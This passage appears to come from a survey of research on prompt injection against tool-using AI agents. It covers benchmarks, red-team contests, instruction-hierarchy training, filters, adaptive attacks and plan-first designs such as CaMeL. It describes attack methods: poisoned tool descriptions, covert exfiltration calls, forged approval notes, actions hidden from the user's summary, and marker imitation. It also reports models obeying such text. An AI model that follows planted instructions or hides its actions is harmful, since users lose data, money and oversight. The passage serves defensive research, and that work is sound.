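In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer against attacks in tool results was less safe against attacks in tool descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so knowing which of two models better resists one kind of attack is almost no help in predicting which better resists the other.

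The hidden risk varies widely between models. Counting whichever of the two places was worse, rather than tool results alone, raised a model's attack success rate by 9.1 percentage points on average, but most of that average came from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, and the median increase was only 1.4 points. Sakib and colleagues used one main family of attack wording, and they ran eight of the models on only 25 cases in the Slack environment. The largest gaps are too wide for chance to explain, but the ranking of closely matched models is uncertain.

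Attack success still varied widely by application. Averaged over the 13 models, attacks in tool results succeeded 58% of the time in Slack, 43% in travel, 39% in banking and 10% in the office workspace. Testing only the office tools would have made the models look much safer than testing only Slack.

### Poisoned descriptions on real servers

AgentDojo's tools are simulated, whereas *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 353 real tools from 45 publicly used MCP servers and adds one poisoned tool to each test. The poisoned tool's description contains an instruction to misuse one of the real tools, for example by reading a private key before any file operation. The poisoned tool never has to run, so restricting what it can do would not help.

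Wang and colleagues give a total of 1,348 cases, although their own breakdown by type adds up to 1,497. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, from 5.1% for Qwen3 14B with step-by-step reasoning switched off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The rates differed by type of attack:

- Changing an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time.
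- Triggering an unrelated harmful call when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function succeeded 36.7% of the time.
- Triggering a harmful call during some other related task succeeded 26.7% of the time.

Changing an argument probably works best because the model still calls the tool that the user's request needs, with only one detail wrong. Models almost never recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, and it explicitly refused less than 3% of the time. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the instruction.

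Wang and colleagues also moved attacks from *InjecAgent* into tool descriptions, but succeeded against Qwen3 8B at most 0.1% of the time. They suggest the attacks failed because the instructions didn't specify when to act, which matters if a model reads them long before acting. But the text that Sakib and colleagues moved into descriptions worked well against several models, so the failure seems to depend on the particular wording and model.

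An attack can succeed without disrupting the user's task. In *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a poisoned tool description contains an instruction to finish the user's task and then make one more call, which sends a record of the exchange to the attacker's logging tool. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five servers, including GitHub and PayPal. In the 18 combinations of model and server where the tools ran properly, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs. In 16 of them, the share of user tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who looked only at the agent's work would have noticed little. The attack requires that someone has already connected the attacker's server and that the application allows the extra call without requiring approval.

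### When the attacker controls more than the tools

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of attacks, with 20 types in 245 cases on real MCP servers. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. Overall attack success rates ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3 235B to 48.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

These totals mix attackers with different powers. In about three quarters of the cases, the attacker controls a server. In 12%, the attacker has altered the application and can rewrite the user's request or forge an identity before the model reads anything. Attacks through the application succeeded 82% of the time, and one type succeeded against every model in every case. A model has no obvious way to detect that the application changed a request, so these results are better evidence about insecure applications than about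 models.

Success rates varied widely even among attacks through tool descriptions. Descriptions that redirected the agent to another tool succeeded 71% of the time, while the other kinds of poisoned description averaged 19%. An average success rate for "tool poisoning" therefore depends heavily on how many cases of each kind a benchmark includes.

Financial analysis was the most vulnerable of the five domains, at 47%, and web search the least, at 30%. Zong and colleagues suggest that models got further with the financial tasks, which gave attacks more opportunities, and that searching offers an attacker fewer useful actions. But the researchers paired each task with only one attack, so some of the difference may come from which attacks they assigned to each domain.

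### An online shop with two browser agents

Agents that shop on a user's behalf read text from sellers and reviewers who have a financial interest in what the agents buy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who are not the MCPTox group, tested this in *Who Pays the Price?* with a benchmark called StakeBench. It uses a working copy of an online shop, and the attacker can do only what an ordinary participant could, such as write a review, leave a rating or edit a seller's product information.

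The benchmark has 264 cases, made by applying 22 attack templates to 12 product categories. Thirteen of the templates are indirect injections, and the rest alter the user's own request for comparison. The researchers tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two models, and ran every case three times, for 3,168 runs in total. The indirect attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Browser agent | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Flash |
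|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| BrowserUse | 53.0% | 53.9% |

Unlike the experiments on refusals, this comparison tests the same model on the same tasks and the same site through two different pieces of software. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the attack success rate by 27 points in NanoBrowser but by only one point in BrowserUse. NanoBrowser was safer than BrowserUse with GPT-5 but riskier with Gemini. Each figure is based on only 13 templates, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the pattern supports Meta's claim that the way developers build tools into a model makes the risk hard to control. A developer could not have predicted these rates by testing the models alone. It is less clear which part of the software matters, since NanoBrowser divides planning and navigation between separate modules and BrowserUse does everything in one loop.

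Attacks worked best when the attacker's goal was close to the user's. The agents bought the attacker's product in 71% to 79% of runs when it was in the category the user was shopping for, and in about 30% when it was from another category. Attacks with a goal other than a purchase succeeded in 6% of runs against BrowserUse and 28% against NanoBrowser. The most effective of these attacks are also the hardest for the user to notice, because the agent still buys the kind of product the user wanted.

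The agent's starting point also affected how often attacks succeeded. One group of attacks succeeded in 71% of runs when BrowserUse started on the shop's homepage and in 97% when it started directly at the planted text. The run records suggest that the agent was equally susceptible in both settings but failed in many of the homepage runs before it reached the attack. If so, making agents better at long tasks could raise the success rate of attacks against them even if their resistance stayed the same.

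When the researchers paired a hostile review with a star rating that contradicted it, the attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 56% to 19%. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the attack 86% of the time with either rating. GPT-5 may have treated the mismatch as suspicious, but this offers little protection because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating. Images can carry attacks too. In a small experiment with three packs of cola, adding false promotional claims to one pack's picture raised its share of the agent's choices from 10% to 77%.

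### Network operations and false approvals

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that help run computer networks. Such an agent reads support tickets, system logs and chat messages, then chooses a tool. Most of the six mock tools are fairly harmless, such as one that fetches logs, but one changes the network's configuration. The benchmark has 130 scenarios, 80 of which contain attacks.

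Three small open models without added safeguards chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack runs. On 40 ordinary scenarios without planted instructions, they did so in only 2 of 120 runs, so the attacks clearly caused the failures. Under attack, the rate was 96% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 93% for Mistral 7B and 59% for Llama 3.1 8B. Crude commands to ignore the rules succeeded in 67.5% of runs, while more plausible claims, such as a note that a manager had already approved the change, succeeded in 97.5%.

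The models could see such a note but not the official approval record that would have shown it was false. They also made all 30 of the changes that really had been approved, so they barely distinguished true approvals from false ones. This is an example of the earlier structural argument that the same call can be safe or harmful depending on facts outside the text. Even a better model could not have told from the ticket alone whether a change had been approved, though it could have asked for confirmation.

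These very high rates do not carry over to the leading models, which are far more capable and have had far more safety training than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The benchmark also covers only the first tool call, so it misses cases where an agent would notice the problem later or where a harmless-looking first step leads to a harmful one.

### Public contests

In a contest, people invent new attacks and revise the ones that fail. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a large one in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings, competing for $171,800 in prizes. They caused over 62,000 policy violations, and every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden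 behaviour.

Participants could attack directly, as the user, or indirectly, through data from a third party. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For forbidden tool actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose where to use each method, so the comparison was not controlled, but it suggests that the models were much more vulnerable to attacks in text that arrived through a tool than in text from the user.

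*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Gray Swan's next large contest, which covered only indirect attacks and set a harder goal. Attackers had to make the agent take a harmful action and then give the user a final reply that did not reveal it. In one scenario, a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent mail. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

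Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus in 13. No attack on Opus succeeded in the other 24, although participants made about 12,000 attempts on it overall, an average of more than 300 per scenario.

Agents that called ordinary tools were the most vulnerable, failing 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents. But whether ordinary tools or a screen was safer depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 16.2% of the time with a screen and 8.9% with ordinary tools, and Opus was also more vulnerable with a screen.

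### Attacks that carry over between models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models at rates of 44% to 81%, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Opus. The 2025 contest had shown the same asymmetry, and models from the same developer had tended to share weaknesses. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on one model and use it on many others, especially if the first model is hard to attack.

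Some attacks also needed very little adaptation to new tasks. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Other common attacks imitated the model's private reasoning or the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's. Imitating these markers exploits the weakness behind the structural argument about a single stream of text.

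### What the scores measure

A fixed test set gives every model the same attacks, which makes comparisons fair and easy to repeat. Its main drawback is that developers can train on those attacks. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so GPT-5.4's perfect score against the benchmark's attacks in tool results could reflect general resistance, familiarity with this style of attack or both. The model's 29% failure rate when the same text appeared in tool descriptions suggests that its resistance depends at least partly on where the text appears. A real attacker would also change an attack that failed, as researchers do when they retest defences with adaptive attacks.

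Contests reduce this problem but do not remove it. Gray Swan shared the attacks on each developer's models with that developer, so future models may resist those attacks without resisting new ones. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues plan to keep running the contest with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds through August 2026 and a public bug bounty that pays people to attack the software of commercial agents.

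Contest rates also do not measure the chance that an ordinary user will suffer an attack. Contestants are skilled, motivated by prizes and able to try again at once. In Gray Swan's indirect contest, they could also see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker often would not. A few of them had a disproportionate influence on the results. For each of the four most widely applicable templates, one person wrote all the successful examples.

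In another respect, the rates understate the danger. A 0.5% success rate counts all the failed attempts people made while looking for an attack that worked, but once they found one, they could reuse it. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had already worked on, at least half worked again. For a company whose agent reads thousands of emails a day, the risk from a known working attack is much closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

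### Whether stronger models are more resistant

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often tried but failed to carry out the attacker's instruction. Similarly, in MCP-SafetyBench, attacks tended to succeed more often against models that completed more user tasks (a correlation of 0.57 across 13 models).

*MCPTox* also concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable, but its results support this only in part. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised attack success by 22 to 35 percentage points in each of four Qwen3 models. Size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, attack success was 42% at 8 billion parameters, 27% at 14 billion, 59% at 32 billion and 51% at 235 billion. In MCP-SafetyBench, reasoning models as a group did no worse than the others.

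The contests provide weak evidence of the opposite. In Gray Swan's indirect contest, models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation (−0.31) could easily be due to chance. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though the two models had almost the same science score. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to attack, with success rates of 0.5% against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5.

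Greater capability alone therefore does not reliably make a model more resistant, and the developer's training seems to matter more. Newer models can still be considerably more resistant than older ones. The rerun contest attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model, because people had developed some of those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

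## Tests of safety training and filters

The contests suggest that how a developer trains a model affects how well it resists planted instructions. Developers can also add filters that check a model's input and output. Both methods stop most attacks researchers have collected in advance, but they stop far fewer when someone studies the defence and keeps revising the attack.

### Ranking instructions by source

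Meta supported its claim about tools by citing *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper. Wallace and colleagues argue that prompt injection works because models give a stranger's text about the same priority as a developer's instructions. The paper therefore ranks text by its source: the system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool results last.

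The model should still follow many lower-ranked instructions. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request that it speak Spanish is *aligned* with the developer's instructions. A request that it become a gardening assistant is *misaligned*, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

To teach the first kind of behaviour, Wallace and colleagues had a model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions in tool results, they made examples in three steps:

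1. They took an existing example in which a model searches the web and answers a question.
2. A second model, which earned rewards for confusing the first, inserted an instruction into the search results, such as a request to include a link to a certain site.
3. They trained the first model to give its original answer, as though the insertion were not there.

GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on examples of the instruction hierarchy resisted attacks better on every main test, by up to 63%, than a copy that had the same training without those examples. It also did better, by up to 34%, on types of attack deliberately left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without training, helped much less. The main drawback of the training was that the model refused more harmless requests on two tests that used prompts designed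 to resemble attacks.

The test with new tools was fairly easy in one respect, because the same attacking model wrote both the training examples and the test injections.

The paper supports only part of Meta's claim. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, so they would agree that full mitigation is hard. But they do not attribute the difficulty to the variety of tools, and their result is evidence against that explanation, since training with one tool helped with others.

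### Hierarchy training in 2026

OpenAI later moved to reinforcement learning on a new set of tasks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank system, developer, user and tool messages in that order and give an exact rule for resolving conflicts. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies and *C*ᵢ the replies that the *i*th source would accept. Going down the ranking,

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

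So the model follows instructions from each source unless they conflict with instructions from a higher one. Taken literally, this rule gives tool results too much authority. A web page could contain an instruction to email a copy of the agent's answer to a third person, and the agent would comply unless a higher source had ruled that out. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a tool result as misaligned, but an agent that follows their policy strictly can't carry out a user's request to follow the steps in a file.

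Each training task sets a simple rule for replies that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN or always writing valid JSON. An attacking model tries several messages on the current version of the model being trained, then submits one that is likely to make it break the rule. Some tasks reward the model being trained for complying with harmless requests that look forbidden, so that it does not learn to refuse everything.

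Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini in this way. Its average score across 16 tests of resisting conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections against agents, where 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.44 to 1.00. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test from Meta, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Science and mathematics scores barely changed, but the model's score on a measure of user preference fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

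Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues tried an even more artificial kind of training in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026). Each of their 9,544 examples has two instructions, each meant to be applied to the other. For example, the system instruction might be to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's instruction might be to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model learns to apply the higher-ranked instruction and to treat the other as text.

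Chen and colleagues measured success under conflict divided by success on the same task without conflict. After training, this ratio rose by an average of 34.3 percentage points across four benchmarks for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. In one test, a user asked for an analysis of a software project whose README file contained a request to run an installer. Qwen tried to run the installer before training, but afterwards it summarised the project and asked whether to run it. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to their models.

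More training does not determine which rank each piece of text should have. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix a small set of role labels during training, while an agent may read text from many sources that deserve different levels of trust. For example, an email from the user's manager and one from a stranger both arrive as tool results. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, so the model must learn to resolve conflicts between 10 pairs of ranks. With *k* ranks there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 ranks would give 190.

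The same text can also be either an instruction or data depending on the user's task, as *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes. An email asking for project details is just content if the user wants a summary of it, but it becomes a request to disclose those details if the user wants the agent to deal with it.

### Training a model to treat data as data

A stricter approach is to give untrusted text its own role and train the model never to follow instructions in it. *SecAlign* (2024) introduced one such method, and *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for agents.

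Suppose the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the untrusted text reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The training example pairs this input with a good answer (an omelette recipe) and a bad one (a history of yoga). Let *g* be how many times likelier the model in training is to write the good answer than a frozen copy of the original model, and *b* the same ratio for the bad answer. Training minimises

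loss = −log *σ*(*β*(log *g* − log *b*))

where *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls as the good answer gains on the bad one.

When the injected question always came at the end of the training examples, Llama 3.3 70B learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's first step is usually the user's own request. It then completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Putting the question at the start in about half the examples raised this to 84.5%, compared with 59.8% for the original model. The success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

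None of the training examples involved tools, so this resistance carried over to a new setting. The resistance depends on the surrounding software labelling untrusted text correctly, which is easy for a web page but harder for a document that the user wrote with a stranger. The original SecAlign paper also warns that the method is not a standalone solution.

### Filters and false alarms

A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It can check a request before the main model reads it, a tool result before it enters the context, or an answer or tool call before the software acts on it. Unlike training, a filter works with models the developer cannot change.

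In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 with Llama Guard 3, a filter it had trained partly on answers based on real search results. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the filter caught 88.4% of harmful responses in a test of tool use but wrongly flagged 17.6% of harmless ones, compared with 4.0% for English responses in general.

A false positive rate of 17.6% is a serious problem when harmful items are rare. If a company checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, the filter produces:

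- 0.884 × 100 ≈ 88 correct alarms, with about 12 harmful items missed
- 0.176 × 9,900 ≈ 1,742 false alarms

Fewer than 5% of the alarms are correct. In Meta's test, 77.4% were correct, but the published rates imply that about 40% of the test items were harmful. The problem is worse for agents because they take many steps. If each step of a harmless task had an independent 17.6% chance of a false alarm, a five-step task would trigger at least one 62% of the time. Ordinary tool use may be easier to classify than Meta's test items, in which case false alarms would be rarer than estimated here. A developer can also reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful items.

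In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 3 was still much better than GPT-4 at classifying search calls, wrongly flagging 17.4% of the harmless ones compared with GPT-4's 52.5%. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the filter cut violations by 65% on average across its benchmarks. In English, filtering both requests and responses cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals.

Llama Guard checks for harmful content, so it may miss an injected instruction that seems harmless. Meta released a second filter, Prompt Guard, to detect injections and jailbreaks. It caught 99.5% of injections similar to its training examples but only 71.4% of indirect ones. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), another Meta paper, particularly recommends Prompt Guard for third-party content, where indirect injections appear. It also notes that some injections may be too specific to an application for a general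 filter to detect.

Some filters from 2026 have much lower error rates. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a detector that uses the internal layers of a Llama model. Its false positive rate ranged from about 1% to 8% and its miss rate from almost zero to 22%, depending on the model and settings. With one of the better settings for Llama 3.1 8B, it wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless items and missed 4.4% of attacks. If 100 of 10,000 items were attacks, it would raise about 96 correct alarms and 178 false ones, so roughly a third of its alarms would be correct. This is a large improvement over Llama Guard 3, although the two look for different things and were tested differently.

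Disguised attacks in long documents remain hard to detect. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) combines several detection techniques, which together caught all 20 short attacks in one test but only 22 of 30 reworded injections in long business documents. That 73% is close to Prompt Guard's figure from two years earlier, but it is a rough estimate because it is based on only 30 examples.

### Re-tests by attackers who adapt

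Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead used adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for a particular defence, to re-test ten published defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For Meta-SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

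Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers would know how each defence worked and have plenty of computing power. They considered attackers who could see the model's internal numbers, the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or only its final output. One automated attacker received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. Another, which searched for attacks by trial and error, had up to 800 attempts per case and could see a filter's confidence score. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was in place.

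The search gave these results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks text by its source) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after tool results) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
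| Prompt Guard, later version | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI's filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. The methods that only changed the prompt barely reduced task completion but gave almost no protection.

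A fixed test can overstate a model's resistance to attack. Without any added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. GPT-5.4's perfect score against AgentDojo's fixed attacks in tool results may also overstate its resistance.

People did even better than the search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Among participants who tried them all, the best succeeded in 75%.

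Short tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to protect a secret from an attacker that learned from earlier attempts. With sandwiching, 0.4% of attempts leaked something over 25 rounds, and 3.8% did over 277 rounds. The paper concludes that tests with fewer than 50 to 100 rounds risk seriously overestimating a defence.

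Like the contest results, these rates don't show how often real attackers would succeed, since an attacker who sends an email usually can't see the agent's reasoning or a filter's score. But anyone can practise attacks on a commercial product through their own account, and many of the defences are public. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against them.

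### Combining defences

If each defence misses different attacks, several together should miss fewer. The largest test of this idea is DefenseComposer, a framework that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Composer*, used to run AgentDojo with 13 defences. They compared 65 single defences and ordered combinations with an undefended agent. Including further tests, they recorded 26,222 runs. Three of the main results, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash, were:

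| Defences | User tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of attacks tailored to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Two | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Four | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The pair of defenses marked untrusted text and limited the tools available to the agent. The combination of four marked untrusted text, checked each proposed tool call and used two programs to clean tool results. No fixed attack succeeded against the combination of four, largely because the agent could hardly do anything; it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Against tailored attacks, the combination was no safer than the pair.

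The researchers examined the 38 failed tasks and attributed 30 to interactions between defences. In a separate trace, a defence that marks untrusted text added its marker to a file's identifier. The agent passed on the altered identifier, and the file tool reported that no such file existed. In another trace, a defence that rewords text changed a message the user wanted posted exactly as written. Tracking where cleaned text came from raised the completion rate of the four-defence combination from 5% to 35%, and no fixed attacks succeeded.

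An AI coding agent could make many such repairs by itself. Given 11 rules drawn from the earlier failures, OpenAI's Codex repaired six new pairs of defences, and the repaired systems completed every ordinary task in the scored runs. When Codex had only the source code, the systems completed 85.4% of these tasks. The test used fixed attacks and only eight ordinary tasks per pair, so it is better evidence that combined defences can remain useful than that they are secure.

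The kind of defence mattered more than the number of defences. Pairs that only changed or filtered text let through 7.1% of fixed attacks on average, while pairs that combined a text defence with a check or limit on tool calls let through 1.7%. Similarly, in the secret-keeping experiment, filtering the output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks, while a combination of defences that relied on the model's judgement still allowed leaks. But a secret is unusually easy to protect because developers know in advance what the filter should look for. They have no comparable list of every improper email an agent might send.

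Extra safeguards can also be redundant. Guo and colleagues added several common safeguards to GPT-5 Mini before and after hierarchy training. Some helped the original model with little loss of general performance. On the trained model, they improved resistance to fixed attacks only slightly, reduced general performance more than on the original, and in some cases made the model less resistant. However, a monitor that checked each reply slowed down an automated attacker that learned from its failures.

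### What imperfect layers are worth

Defenders can reply that imperfect layers of protection are still useful because they make attacks harder, stop people who will not try very hard, and prevent failures that involve no attacker. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The best evidence on cost comes from Guo and colleagues, who paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini and revise their attempts. For each combination of a system and a type of task, the people who succeeded shared a bounty, usually of $510:

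| System | Average attempts per assignment | Assignments with a successful attack | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| With hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| With hierarchy training and a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Attackers therefore tried harder and succeeded less. This is strong evidence that training makes attacks harder, but weaker evidence that the monitor does, because 7.1% of 268 assignments is only about 19 successes. An assignment was one person's attempt at one type of task, and usually 17 people worked on each combination, so the chance that at least one of them succeeded was probably much higher than 7.1%. The tasks were also simple rules about text, so the experiment does not measure how much harder these defenses make it to trigger a harmful tool call.

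Other results suggest that defenses do require extra effort from attackers, but often not much. In Nasr and colleagues' search, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, and Meta-SecAlign raised it from 14 to 37 compared with the Llama model it was based on. An automated attacker can easily make 46 attempts. Tailored attacks succeeded 8% of the time against DefenseComposer's pair and 18% when the researchers replayed them against an undefended agent, so the pair stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The Gray Swan contest showed that a successful attack can often be reused, so an attacker may need to make the extra effort only once.

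The choice of model can matter as much as the added defence. Without any defence, the search needed a median of 58 attempts against GPT-5 Mini and 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the secret-keeping experiment, the attacker took 300 rounds to reach its strongest result against Claude, compared with 10 against Gemini and GPT-5.4.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a better result for layered defences. Its defence stopped 94% of fixed injections, and attacks coordinated across several sources of text failed in all 30 scenarios. However, the attacker was a single open model with much less help than Nasr and colleagues gave theirs. In some attacks it had only ordinary replies to go on, which did not show whether an attempt had worked.

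There is good evidence that training and filters reduce ordinary failures. When OpenAI put safety rules in the system message, hierarchy training cut GPT-5 Mini's unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7% on conversations that resemble difficult real ones. Llama Guard, a filter, cut violations by 65%. Most people who make harmful requests do not spend hours refining them, so these gains probably prevent a lot of harm, even though a determined attacker can undo them.

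### Whether gains carry over to new tools

Against fixed attacks, training with some tools helps quite a lot with others, which is evidence against Meta's suggestion that the variety of tools is the main obstacle. Wallace and colleagues trained on injections in web pages and saw improvement with other tools. Meta-SecAlign's training and training on goal-goal conflicts included no tool results, yet both made models more resistant to injections in tool results. Filters seem to generalize less well, judging by the gap between Prompt Guard's 99.5% and 71.4%.

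The results are much worse when attacks are adaptive and the tools are unfamiliar. In the clearest test, adaptive attacks succeeded in 96% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, which had not been trained on AgentDojo's tools. They succeeded in every case against the Llama model it is based on. Adaptive attacks were a much greater problem for Meta-SecAlign than unfamiliar tools were.

Tool descriptions are an exception, because OpenAI puts them in the system message, which has the highest rank. Training a model to trust that message above all others doesn't teach it to distrust a poisoned description inside it. This could help explain why GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to instructions in tool descriptions than in tool results, although nobody has tested whether hierarchy training is the cause. A developer could give descriptions from outside servers a lower rank, but the model would still have to rely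 on them to use the tools.

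## Tests of systems that restrict which calls can run

Training and filters are meant to keep a model from choosing a harmful call. Other defences leave the model unchanged and put software between it and its tools, which can block a call even after an attacker has fooled the model. Nasr and colleagues did not re-test the strictest of these designs, where the main question is how much useful work the agent can still do.

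### Writing the plan before reading the data

The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, both describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the agenda to the client named in the meeting notes:

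1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program: open the notes, find the client's address, send the agenda.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the notes.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and keeps track of the label.
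5. Before the email goes out, a policy for the mail tool checks the labels on the arguments and allows or blocks the call.

A hidden command in the notes to delete the user's calendar would have no effect, because the program's plan is fixed and has no step that deletes anything. Labels and policies are still needed to protect the arguments of the calls. The notes could contain a false address, for example, and only the policy in step 5 can stop the program from using it, perhaps by refusing addresses from documents that outsiders can edit.

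*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that work through a screen. Planning is harder for these agents because the planner has to write the whole program, including branches for what the screen might show, before any model has seen the screen.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, summarise CaMeL's original results. CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for some models. Its main configuration completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Across six configurations, the loss in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

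*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports an independent test with two inexpensive models. The test used AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn is a set of shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks in which later steps depend more on what the agent finds in earlier ones.

| Benchmark and model | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
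| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 72% | 41% | 15.8% | 0.11% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 88% | 72% | 33.3% | 0.28% |
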